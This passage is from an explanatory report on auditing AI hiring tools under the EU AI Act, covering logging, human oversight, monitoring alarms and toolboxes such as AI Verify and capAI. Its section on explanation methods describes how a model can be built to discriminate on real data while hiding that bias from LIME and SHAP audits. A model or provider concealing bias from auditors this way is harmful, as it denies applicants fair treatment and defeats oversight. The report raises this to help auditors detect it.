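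This is useful to a developer because, if the career gap lowers women's scores in many applications, it is a likely cause of a low impact ratio. ISO/IEC recommends explanation techniques for finding such causes. But the 6 points only describe how the model behaves, and don't show that people with career gaps do the job worse or that an employer may lawfully hold a gap against them.

The number also depends on choices that the user may not notice. When two inputs carry the same information, such as a career gap and the dates of each job, the method may divide the effect between them so that both seem to have little effect. LIME builds its explanation from random variations of the application, so running it twice can give different explanations.

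A dishonest provider can design a model to hide its bias from explanation software. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race on real data but not on the artificial variations that the software feeds them, so the resulting explanations showed race as having little influence. An auditor who suspects bias should also compare outcomes between groups, which are much harder to fake on a sample the auditor has chosen.

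SHAP was still getting regular releases in 2025. The original LIME package went years without a release after 2020, although people still use it.

### Acceptance testing

The last check before release compares the finished system with the criteria the organisation set at the start. TS 12791 requires the developer to test the whole system as well as the model, using data kept separate from the training data, and to document its approach in a test plan. This fits the requirement in draft EN 18286 to set numerical limits in advance. For the phone-interview tool, the plan might require a true positive rate of at least 75% in each group, a gap of no more than five percentage points between groups, and a written justification for any impact ratio below 0.80.

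Testing should cover the whole system because the interface can add bias that the model doesn't have. If the tool shows low scores in red, recruiters may stop reading those files properly. The provider could give the same files to two groups of recruiters, show the scores to only one group, and compare which candidates each group rejects. ISO/IEC requires tests with users "where appropriate", and the developer decides when they are appropriate.

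The organisation must also name the stakeholders involved in choosing the criteria, and those stakeholders must state whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. This gives stakeholders a larger role than the optional consultation in the draft of EN 18286. However, the organisation decides whom to involve, and it can apparently release the tool even if they are not satisfied.

A passing result can mislead if the provider ran the test several times. A tool with a true impact ratio of 0.70 has about a 21% chance of scoring 0.80 or more in a test with 100 applicants per group. A provider that draws a new sample after each failure has roughly a 70% chance of passing at least once in five tries. With 1,000 applicants per group, that chance falls to about 3%. An employer that receives a test report should therefore ask how many applicants were in each group and how many earlier tests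 the provider ran.

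## What is checked once a system is in use?

An acceptance test shows how one version of the shortlisting tool treated one set of applications, and the result can go out of date. If thousands of applicants start writing their CVs with the same chatbot, polished wording stops being a sign of a careful candidate. Recruiters who questioned the tool's recommendations in the first month may accept them without checking after a run of sensible shortlists. The provider may also change the model.

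Suppose that, after eight months, the provider replaces the language model that reads the CVs. The tool then does better in the provider's tests, matching past recruiters' decisions 91% of the time instead of 88%, but it also marks applicants down more heavily for career gaps. Each month, 2,000 women and 2,000 men apply for the employer's ten posts. The tool shortlists 190 women and 210 men in the month before the update, and 160 women and 240 men in the month after, so women's shortlisting rate falls from 90% of men's to 67%.

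### What the logs have to record

The employer can't trace this change to the update without records. In December 2025, the human oversight guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, listed one draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split that draft, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, covers only logging. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970, the international draft standard on logging.

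The provider must design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people find situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. An event is any change of state or circumstances, and CEN includes an expected change that doesn't happen, such as a recruiter never opening a file that the tool recommended.

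Recording everything would be expensive and intrusive, so the provider has to choose. In the ISO/IEC 24970 draft, which iTeh Standards lists, risk must guide which events the system detects, which of them are relevant and which it logs. For the shortlisting tool, the provider has already identified career gaps as a hazard, so it should log whether the tool found one in a CV. The triggers for an entry fall into three groups:

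- operation, such as a software error or an unusual input;
- automated monitoring, such as a sign of bias or of model drift, in which a model gradually stops fitting the data it receives;
- human oversight, such as a recruiter overruling the tool.

The provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, along with what happens if the log runs out of memory. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, so their initial choice of events will probably change.

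An entry can have five parts. For one rejected applicant, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 3 March, 10:14:07 |
| Source | Ranking model, version 5.0 |
| Type of event | Application scored |
| Content | Application 2217, career gap found, score 61, cut-off 64 |
| Priority | Normal |

If a harm is irreversible, CEN's draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A lost job is close to irreversible. Applicants may not discover a pattern until a union or a journalist has collected cases for a year, so the AI Act's general minimum of six months would be too short.

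### What an investigator can reconstruct

For traceability, CEN's draft requires that an authority or the provider be able to determine from the logs whether the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. An investigator could therefore establish that version 5.0 scored application 2217, that the score fell three points short and that no recruiter opened the file.

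The applicant would probably ask instead whether the old version would have shortlisted her. The provider can answer only by running version 4.0 on the same application, so it must have kept the old model and someone must have kept the application. Privacy rules discourage keeping such personal data, and the ISO/IEC draft allows organisations to remove identifying details from logs. Logs with no link to a person can't help an individual applicant, though they can still reveal patterns. The employer could keep the list matching application numbers to names separately and open it only for a complaint or an investigation.

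### How the draft standard specifies human oversight

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, defines automation bias as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs and describes the division of responsibility for it as asymmetric. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the employer decides, for example, how many files a recruiter must read in a morning. VDE divides responsibility similarly, with design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers.

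DIN published the draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. According to the scope in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the standard is mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, so an employer that only uses the tool isn't its main audience.

The draft ties oversight to risk management. It covers the identification of risk scenarios, the time available to react, and the choice and documentation of measures. It sorts the measures into three categories, which might work like this for the shortlisting tool:

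- Retrospective review: an auditor reads a sample of rejected applications every quarter.
- Intervention after an alert: the tool holds back its rejections when women's shortlisting rate drops sharply, and a recruiter examines them.
- Continuous monitoring: a recruiter watches the ranking as it forms, which is rarely worth the time in hiring.

The time available to react largely determines which of these is useful. If the tool emails rejections within a minute, a quarterly review only finds people whom the employer has already turned away. If the employer waits a week before sending rejections, an alert can still come in time to correct them.

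The draft also sets separate requirements for four kinds of intervention: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and moving the system to a safe state. With a hiring tool, a recruiter might ignore the ranking, add an applicant to the shortlist, or withdraw a rejection. The safe state could be an unsorted list of applications.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

An assessor can confirm that an override button exists without learning whether anyone uses it well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. Checklists are straightforward, but they may not reduce risk as the Act intends, and they have no natural end, since they could cover anything from a reviewer's skills to the maximum length of a shift. prEN 18229-3 has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it,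 and experiments suggest that testing matters more.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or when the AI was unbiased, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. They weren't hiring for a real employer, and a real tool's bias may be subtler, but that should also make it harder to notice.

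Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

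A better tool can even lead its users to make worse judgments. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 CVs. Those with a more accurate AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with a weaker one. If the updated shortlisting tool seems better to the recruiters, they may become less likely to catch its new mistake.

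A single test before launch is therefore not enough. The employer could repeat the test with planted errors after some months of use, when recruiters have become used to good recommendations, and again after each major update. Dratsch and colleagues' design is a useful model because it began with a run of correct suggestions. The planted files should be invented or old, so that no real applicant loses a place because of the test.

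### Which alarm should fire, and who must act?

The draft of EN 18286, from CEN-CENELEC, requires the provider to monitor the tool from its release until nobody uses it. It calls for an "active and systematic" approach that tracks whether risk controls work, using indicators and feedback from affected people as well as customers. Where applicable, the provider must define in advance what counts as a breach, which can be a single event, several events over a period, a shift in performance or a value outside a set range.

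The provider and the employer might agree on four alarms:

| Alarm | Trigger | The employer (deployer) | The provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New version | The model's version number changes | Compares shortlists from both versions on old applications | Announces the update with test results for each group |
| Gap between groups | Women's monthly shortlisting rate falls below 80% of men's | Stops rejections, has recruiters read the files and tells the provider | Finds the cause, restores the old version and checks other customers |
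| Unfamiliar applications | The share unlike the training data passes 10% | Checks whether staff are using the tool for the wrong jobs | Tests the tool on applications of the new kind |
| Weak oversight | Recruiters catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | Gives recruiters more time or training | Improves the interface and the instructions |

After the update, the version alarm should fire on the first day and the gap alarm at the end of the month. An alarm based only on accuracy would not fire, because accuracy rose.

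Checking monthly is a compromise between speed and false alarms. If the true ratio stays at 0.90, chance alone will push the monthly figure below 0.80 about once a year, which is tolerable when an alarm only starts an investigation. If the true ratio is 0.67, the alarm will go off in the first month about 97% of the time. An alarm for each post would be quicker, but with only 40 places on a shortlist it would go off needlessly about three times in ten, and people would soon ignore it.

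Under the AI Act, the employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. The provider may never learn applicants' sex or who gets an interview. Where the provider can't detect a fault without the deployer, CEN-CENELEC's draft requires it to include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions if these are necessary to reduce the risk. An employer that hasn't received such instructions should ask for them before signing.

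### When a fault becomes a serious incident

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives providers the duty to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authorities. Besides deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, the definition covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property or the environment, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm. The CEN-CENELEC draft shortens the usual 15 days to ten for a death and two for critical infrastructure.

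The European Commission consulted until November 2025 on draft guidance about serious incidents under the EU AI Act. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as two of the draft's examples of malfunction. A malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. DLA Piper reports broad criticism from industry that many of the terms are undefined or vague.

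The provider of the shortlisting tool may find within a week that the new model caused the gap, but it is harder to tell whether the gap is a "breach". Whether it is unlawful indirect discrimination depends on whether the employer can justify penalising career breaks, and a court might take two years to decide. The provider has 15 days to report, so it has an obvious reason to call the problem a quality issue. Reporting every gap would overwhelm the authorities with weak cases, but a gap seems worth reporting if it triggers an agreed alarm, comes from the tool and has no ready justification. The draft lets the provider file an incomplete first report, which makes waiting for legal certainty harder to excuse.

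### When a change needs a new assessment

A provider must reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". CEN's draft repeats the Act's definition with small differences. The modification must come after release, the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment, and it must either affect compliance with the legal requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

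Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this to a retailer that screens applicants for entry-level jobs. The paper is for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, both of which supported or contributed to the project. If the retailer starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the changes are likely to be substantial. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

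| Change | Who makes it | The difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using the tool for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | More people affected, but no new data or functions |
| Retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Routine, but results may shift between groups |
| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off | Retailer | The vendor provides these settings |
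| Replacing the underlying language model | Vendor | Accuracy changes significantly, but the vendor may have planned for it |

Using the tool for every job probably should count as a substantial modification, because the vendor assessed it only for entry-level retail work. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system may become its provider, so the retailer could take on all the provider's duties.

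Whether an update counts as planned depends largely on what the provider wrote in its first assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the assessment's scope. A provider could write, "We may replace the language model with a newer version," and later treat almost any replacement as planned. One remedy is to use the limits that the draft of EN 18286 lets providers set for planned changes. If the plan for the shortlisting tool requires the rate at which it shortlists women to stay above 80% of the rate for men, the new model falls outside the plan and the provider can't describe the update as routine. But the draft makes such limits optional, and a plan that covers only overall accuracy would allow the same update. Requiring limits for each affected group would close most of this gap.

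A change to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's risk scores to set the alarm thresholds in another vendor's patient monitor. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the monitor's maker tested it with the old scores, so it may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even if each system passes its own assessment.

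### The applicants nobody sees

The employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so monitoring can't directly show when the tool has turned away an excellent one. Retraining can make this worse if the model is trained only on data about the people it selected, because those data contain no evidence that it was wrong about the others.

Recruiters can partly answer this from the 20 randomly chosen rejected applications they read for each post. Over ten posts, they read 200 of the 3,600 applications below the cut-off. If they would have shortlisted 6 of the 200, or 3%, the tool probably missed about 108 good applicants that month, though with a sample this small the number could be from 50 to 230. This estimate still relies on recruiters' judgement. Interviewing a few of these applicants would give better evidence, and hiring some would give the best, but few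 employers would choose staff partly at random.

A lack of sensitive data also limits checks for bias. EU data protection law treats ethnicity and health, but not sex, as special categories of data. The European Union now lets deployers as well as providers use special-category data to detect bias, but the data may still be missing. Applicants may leave questions about these characteristics blank, often because they fear discrimination, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

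An employer could instead guess ethnicity from names, but wrong guesses would mix the two groups and could hide part of the gap between them. Suppose 400 of 4,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the tool shortlists 6% of them and 10.4% of the others, a ratio of 0.57. If the method recognised 85% of the minority applicants and mislabelled 5% of the others as minority, the measured ratio would be 0.73, hiding about a third of the gap. The guesses would also create new sensitive records about people who never agreed to provide that information.

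It is usually better to ask applicants on a separate, voluntary form, keep the answers from recruiters, and give the provider only monthly totals for each group. The provider can also run the same CV through the tool twice, once with a two-year career gap and once without, and compare the scores. This test needs no personal data if the CVs are invented. It would have shown in an afternoon how the new model treated career gaps, before any applicant lost a place.

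## How do complete toolboxes work, and how do they differ?

Complete toolboxes make it more likely that a provider will think of useful tests, such as a comparison of paired CVs, which takes an afternoon, because they cover many principles and most of a system's life. They also give the provider a way to record and present its findings. AI Verify, from Singapore, combines a long checklist with software tests. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has a platform for arguing step by step that a system meets an ethical goal. capAI, from Oxford, covers a system from design to retirement, while Z-Inspection uses a team of outside experts.

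### How AI Verify breaks down a principle

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Personal Data Protection Commission launched AI Verify in May 2022. Ten companies had already tested it or given feedback, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). They included Google, Microsoft and X0PA.AI, which sells hiring software. No organisation on the list represents workers or consumers.

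The current edition, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025), added checks for generative AI. It has 11 principles, each with one or more outcomes the company should achieve. For each outcome, the framework lists processes for achieving it and the evidence the company needs to keep. The company ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" for every process and can add an explanation.

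Ten of the 112 numbered processes apply only to generative AI, and eight apply only to "traditional" AI, such as models that sort cases into categories.

| Principle | Processes | Technical test | Example for the shortlisting tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 13 | No | Tell applicants that software ranks them |
| Explainability | 2 | Traditional AI | Measure which inputs drive the score |
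| Reproducibility | 12 | No | Check that the same CV gets a consistent score |
| Safety | 17 | Generative AI | Assess how likely and how severe the harm to applicants is |
| Security | 14 | No | Control who can open the model and the CVs |
| Robustness | 10 | Both | Compare accuracy before and after adding errors to the data |
| Fairness | 11 | Both, with different tests | Compare error rates for women and men |
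| Data governance | 6 | No | Record who labelled the training data |
| Accountability | 16 | No | Compare the tool with alternatives that don't use AI |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No | Send uncertain cases to a recruiter |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | No | Assess the effect on jobs and skills |

A provider of traditional AI therefore has 99 process checks and three technical tests. In a process check, "Yes" means that the company has the right document. One document for human oversight defines the recruiters' role, and the provider can have it on file without knowing whether recruiters notice the tool's mistakes.

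### Fairness, from start to finish

To check the shortlisting tool for fairness, the provider first identifies sensitive features, such as gender and race, and the groups that may be at a disadvantage. The framework refers companies to local rules, including Singapore's guidelines on fair employment and the UK's Equality Act.

Where feasible, the provider then consults affected communities on "the correct definition of fairness". Meetings with eight job applicants would count, with correspondence or minutes as evidence. The provider doesn't have to adopt the definition the applicants prefer.

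It must also show how it chose its fairness measures. There are more than 20, and no system can satisfy them all. The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to develop the toolkit, therefore offers a decision tree for choosing among them. According to the foundation's tutorial on fairness metrics, the user names the sensitive features and the opportunity that the system allocates. For the version of the tool that selects people for phone interviews, the opportunity is an interview. The answers lead to one or more measures.

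The provider next checks whether each group is properly represented in the training data and, where possible, corrects an imbalance, for example by giving the model more examples from a small group. It then runs the technical test, which compares the model's error rates between groups. It also does a counterfactual assessment, which for this tool could mean replacing "Mrs" with "Mr" on a CV to see whether the score changes. After release, it monitors the chosen measures on new data, collects feedback from applicants and offers redress "if feasible".

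The sequence is sensible, but the checks on sensitive features, choice of measure and consultation are oddly marked for traditional AI only. The shortlisting tool reads CVs with a language model, so its provider might treat it as generative AI and skip all three. It would be safer to complete the checks for both kinds of AI, because either kind can keep an applicant from getting an interview.

### What the software runs

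The toolkit runs black-box tests, which means that it examines a model's inputs and outputs without looking inside. The user supplies the model as a file, along with test data. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the toolkit can test models that work with tables or images, and it covers three principles:

- Fairness: It compares eight kinds of error rate or accuracy rate between groups.
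- Explainability: It estimates how much each input contributes to the predictions, using SHAP and two methods that show how predictions change with a single input.
- Robustness: For tables, it searches for altered data that changes the model's predictions, then compares accuracy on the original and altered data. For images, it adds faults such as blurring.

The eight fairness measures overlap because they form four pairs of rates that always add up to 100%. Both rates in a pair therefore show a gap of the same size. For example, one pair is the share of qualified applicants the tool shortlists and the share it misses.

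In the phone-interview example, the tool shortlisted 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, so two of the four pairs show no gap, and a provider that measured only those two could report perfect equality. The third pair differs by 23 percentage points, because 80% of the people shortlisted from group A were qualified, compared with 57% from group B. The fourth differs by 12 points, because 20% of the people rejected from group A were qualified, compared with 8% from group B.

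None of the eight measures compares selection rates, so the impact ratio of 0.70 wouldn't appear either. The written framework lists "disparate impact" among the measures a company might choose, but the provider would probably have to calculate it separately.

The software is free under an open-source licence, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and either the company or an outside tester can use it. It runs on ordinary hardware, and the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* lists more than four processor cores and more than 16 gigabytes of memory as requirements. A separate tool, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on language models.

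The toolkit and the checklist no longer match. The toolkit's feature list still refers to 85 criteria, the number in an older edition. The AI Verify Foundation's web page on the framework offers a newer tool for completing the checks online, but only for generative AI. A provider of traditional AI can use the spreadsheet for the current checks and the toolkit for the tests, and should state which edition each result comes from.

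### What an AI Verify report contains

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample report on an invented company whose model predicts whether people will fail to repay a loan. It follows the older edition of the framework, which has 85 checks. The company answered "Yes" to 32 of them, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. For each principle, the report lists what the company hasn't done, explains the possible consequences and makes recommendations.

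The summary page also shows that three out of three technical tests were "successfully run", which only means that the software finished them. In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the data were altered. The report calls the drop large and suggests improvements, but it doesn't comment on the initial 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The explainability chart is more troubling. It shows gender and race among the eight features behind the model's predictions, which would raise legal concerns for a real lender. The standard text under the chart suggests that the company consider sharing these factors with stakeholders, or grouping them into "more generic categories which are non-sensitive" if sharing them would reveal confidential information. The data are invented, but a real company whose model used race could get the same advice.

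In the fairness test, the differences between the two gender groups range from 0.6 to 4 percentage points. The report makes no further recommendation if the company considers the difference "negligible and acceptable".

### Why there is no pass mark

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)". The 2025 framework omits this sentence but also sets no ethical pass mark. The system's owner chooses the fairness measure. For tests of generative AI, the company names who decides whether a score is acceptable, such as its product manager or risk team.

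A company that can't fail has less reason to hide its weaknesses, and the sample report's 29 "No" answers would be useful to a buyer. But readers then have to decide for themselves what is good enough, and many will just count the "Yes" answers.

Some may also mistake a report for a certificate. X0PA uses AI Verify to check a model that predicts which candidates its clients will shortlist. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, the company says it spent about two weeks learning the toolkit's inputs and outputs, and used fairness measures to choose which features to train the model on. This promotional account gives no test results. On its website, X0PA AI calls itself the first hiring platform "to achieve AI VERIFY certification". An employer might think someone examined the product and passed it, but the toolkit has no pass or fail, so using it can't establish that.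 The Foundation now accredits testing firms, but this doesn't certify the products they test.

### Mapping AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

A company that sells in several countries may have to answer similar questions in each. To reduce this repetition, IMDA and its partners have published crosswalks, tables that match the parts of one framework to those of another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes them as guides to using one framework to meet the other's criteria.

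The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the nine control areas in ISO/IEC 42001 to AI Verify's checks. For example, a company that has completed the transparency checks already has material for the controls on informing interested parties.

But this crosswalk uses the framework's old numbering. Three of the nine areas, on policies, resources and the use of AI, point only to a section 12 that no longer exists. The area on impact assessment points to check 4.1.1, which is now a technical test for generative AI. A provider comparing the two documents will therefore look in the wrong place, although similar checks exist elsewhere, such as the one on AI policy, now under 9.1.1.

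There are two crosswalks to NIST's work. NIST (2023) covers the four functions of NIST's main framework but uses the old numbering. NIST (2025) matches the actions in NIST's generative AI profile to the current checks, so it is more useful, at least for generative AI.

Even an up-to-date match doesn't mean a company has done everything in both frameworks. Nineteen of the NIST actions map to the same AI Verify check, 9.10.1, on getting feedback from people outside the development team. A company could tick "Yes" after one round of interviews and still have most of the nineteen actions left to do. The crosswalks help a company find documents it can reuse, but an auditor should still check them against the original text.

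### Arguing a case with the Turing Institute's platform

The *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, is a free, open-source tool for building assurance cases for ethical goals. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a certain property, with evidence for each step. It shows how the evidence fits together, which a checklist may not do. Engineers have long used assurance cases to show that railways and nuclear plants are safe.

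The team starts with a goal claim, such as "the system is explainable". It then splits the goal into property claims about the system or the project, and links each one to evidence. In one example from the Alan Turing Institute, the property claims are that users have enough training to interpret the system, that the model is easy to interpret by design, and that users can get clear documentation. The evidence is details of the training, the model's architecture and the documents themselves.

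The team also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example for fairness. The claim is that the model's predictions don't reflect structural bias or discrimination. The supporting argument is about how the developers kept such bias out, and the evidence documents what they did.

For the shortlisting tool, the goal might be: "The tool gives equally qualified women and men an equal chance of an interview for sales jobs at this employer." A short version of the case could look like this:

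| Property claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The past decisions used for training are a fair guide to who was qualified | Two experienced recruiters re-rate 300 old applications with names and titles removed | The recruiters share the bias of their predecessors |
| The tool shortlists qualified women and men at equal rates | A test on 2,000 applications it hasn't seen | The labels in the test data are biased |
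| A career gap doesn't lower the score unless the job needs recent experience | The same invented CVs with and without a two-year gap | The model reacts to gaps that the invented CVs don't include |
| Recruiters notice when the tool is wrong | They catch 96 of 120 planted errors | They become less careful after months of use |

This layout shows that the second claim depends on the first, because the test takes its labels from past recruiters' decisions. A checklist could have "Yes" next to both items without showing this.

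A critic can also see what the case leaves out. Its goal covers only sex, so it provides no evidence about ethnicity or age. The goal also covers only one kind of job at one employer, so the provider can't reuse the case for another customer without checking that the claims still hold. The Alan Turing Institute explains that the goal determines which claims and evidence are relevant.

The weakness is that the provider builds the case and naturally looks for evidence in its own favour. It can choose an easy goal or leave out an awkward claim, and a neat diagram may make a weak argument look stronger. The basic structure has no equivalent of the third column above, which shows what would undermine each claim, so a buyer would do well to ask for one.

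### capAI: following the system through its life

In 2022, Floridi, Holweg and colleagues published *capAI*, a procedure for checking a system against the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems could use it to prepare for a conformity assessment, and other companies could use it voluntarily.

Its main part is an internal review protocol that covers five stages: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. For the shortlisting tool, the provider might record why it chose the top 40 as the cut-off during design, where the past hiring decisions came from during development, and who responds if women's shortlisting rate falls during operation. At retirement, which most checklists cover only briefly, the provider would have to decide what to do with the applicants' data.

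The protocol stays inside the company, but capAI also produces two shorter documents. One is a summary datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems. The other is an optional scorecard for customers and the public, which covers the system's purpose, values, data and governance. An applicant could read the scorecard but would have to trust the provider's summary of a review that outsiders can't see.

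capAI has aged because lawmakers changed the Act after 2022. They added rules for general-purpose models, for example, and a duty for some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. A provider that uses capAI today has to compare each step with the final text. Following it also gives no presumption of conformity. The idea of keeping one record from design to retirement is still useful.

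### Z-Inspection: sending in a team

Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues described a very different approach in *Z-Inspection* (2021). Experts from several fields examine one system together, using the EU's ethics guidelines as their framework.

The inspection has three phases. During set-up, the team checks for conflicts of interest and agrees with the system's owner on what to examine. During the assessment, it talks to the people involved and develops scenarios of how they use the system in practice. The experts describe the ethical problems they see in their own words, then relate them to the seven requirements in the EU guidelines. In the last phase, they discuss conflicts between values and give the owner recommendations.

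One of the first inspections concerned software in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. Zicari and colleagues reported the results in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021). The team included philosophers, social scientists and policy makers, as well as technical, legal and medical experts.

In earlier research on about 108,000 recorded calls, the software recognised 84% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 73%. However, 79% of the software's alerts were false, compared with 67% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. In a randomised trial, the alerts made no statistically significant difference to how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognised. Among the arrests that the software flagged, dispatchers recognised 93% when they saw the alert and just over 90% when they didn't.

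Besides these figures, the inspection team examined how people used the software. Dispatchers couldn't see why it had raised an alert, which made it hard to know how far to trust it. The team was also concerned about the false alarms, and about whether the software worked as well for callers who didn't speak Danish as their first language. An accuracy test on recorded calls could reveal whether the software performed worse for these callers, if someone checked, but couldn't show how a dispatcher would respond to an unexplained alert.

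For the shortlisting tool, a scenario might follow a recruiter who has 60 files to read on a Friday afternoon and a manager who expects the list by five. The team might ask what the recruiter would do with a low-ranked application from someone who had spent two years caring for a child. This could reveal a problem that isn't on any checklist. But another team might ask different questions and reach different conclusions, which makes it hard to compare two products this way.

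### How the four compare

| | AI Verify | Turing platform | capAI | Z-Inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Company documents, plus a model file and data for the tests | A goal, claims and evidence | Records from each stage of the system's life | Interviews, documents and scenarios |
| Who judges | The company or an outside tester | The team builds the case and readers judge it | The company | An independent team of experts |
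| Output | Answers, test results and recommendations | A diagram of the argument | An internal review, a datasheet and an optional scorecard | A list of problems and recommendations |
| Main cost | Staff time, since the software is free | Staff time, since the platform is free | Staff time over the system's whole life | Many hours of experts' time |

Free software can still require a lot of staff time. If the provider spent two hours on each of AI Verify's 99 process checks, it would need 198 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work. A Z-Inspection team of ten people who each spent five eight-hour days on the tool would need 400 hours. These assumptions are rough, but a small company could probably manage the AI Verify checks and would struggle to pay for the Z-Inspection team.

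The four also differ in how they might find the tool's bias against career gaps. AI Verify could reveal a difference in outcomes between women and men if the provider chose a suitable measure, and the explainability test might then point to the cause. An assurance case would cover career gaps only if someone wrote a claim about them. capAI might catch the problem during operation, once the provider had monthly figures to review. A Z-Inspection team could find it before release by talking to the right applicant, but might miss it if nobody mentioned a career break.

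It therefore makes sense to combine them. The provider could run AI Verify's tests, use the results as evidence in an assurance case, and ask a few outsiders to challenge the argument. That would cost much less than a full inspection. None of the four specifies how large a gap between women and men is acceptable, so the provider would still have to choose a limit and justify it.

### Finding a tool in the OECD's catalogue

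These four tools are among hundreds. The OECD keeps a public Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI, which includes technical tools such as fairness software, procedural ones such as checklists, and educational material. Developers can submit their own tools, which OECD staff vet. Of the four, AI Verify is both technical and procedural, while the other three are mainly procedural.

An entry in the OECD catalogue is more like a directory listing than a review. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, the OECD's entry for the Turing platform, describes the tool in almost the same words as its makers do. This helps a provider find out which tools exist, but not whether they work. Most of the tools that Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed came with no evidence of whether they work, so a buyer should look for such evidence before choosing a tool from the catalogue.

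### Standards for the tools and for the people who use them

JTC 21, the European committee that writes the AI Act standards, is also writing guidelines on toolboxes. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed them as a technical specification in development, called "Guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues in AI system life cycle". Because they are guidelines, they will probably help companies choose and use tools without requiring any particular one. They would be most useful if they described what evidence to expect from a toolbox, such as whether two teams that assess the same system reach similar results.

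The committee has already finished EN 18274:2026, which sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. A further specification, still in development, gives guidance on training organisations in AI ethics. Competence matters for all four toolboxes, because someone has to choose the fairness measure in AI Verify, notice a missing claim in an assurance case, or ask the right question in an interview.

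The standard also addresses part of Mittelstadt's objection that AI development has no equivalent of the medical profession. Employers now have a common description of what an AI ethicist should be able to do. But the AI Act doesn't require a provider to employ an ethicist. Even if the provider employs a competent one, who may recognise that the tool penalises career breaks, the sales director can still decide to release it.

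## Do toolboxes and audits change how systems are built and used?

A toolbox can work as intended and still leave applicants no better off if a company's sales director can overrule its ethicist. Researchers have often tested whether developers can use toolboxes, but have seldom tested whether using them makes products fairer.

### Why there is so little evidence

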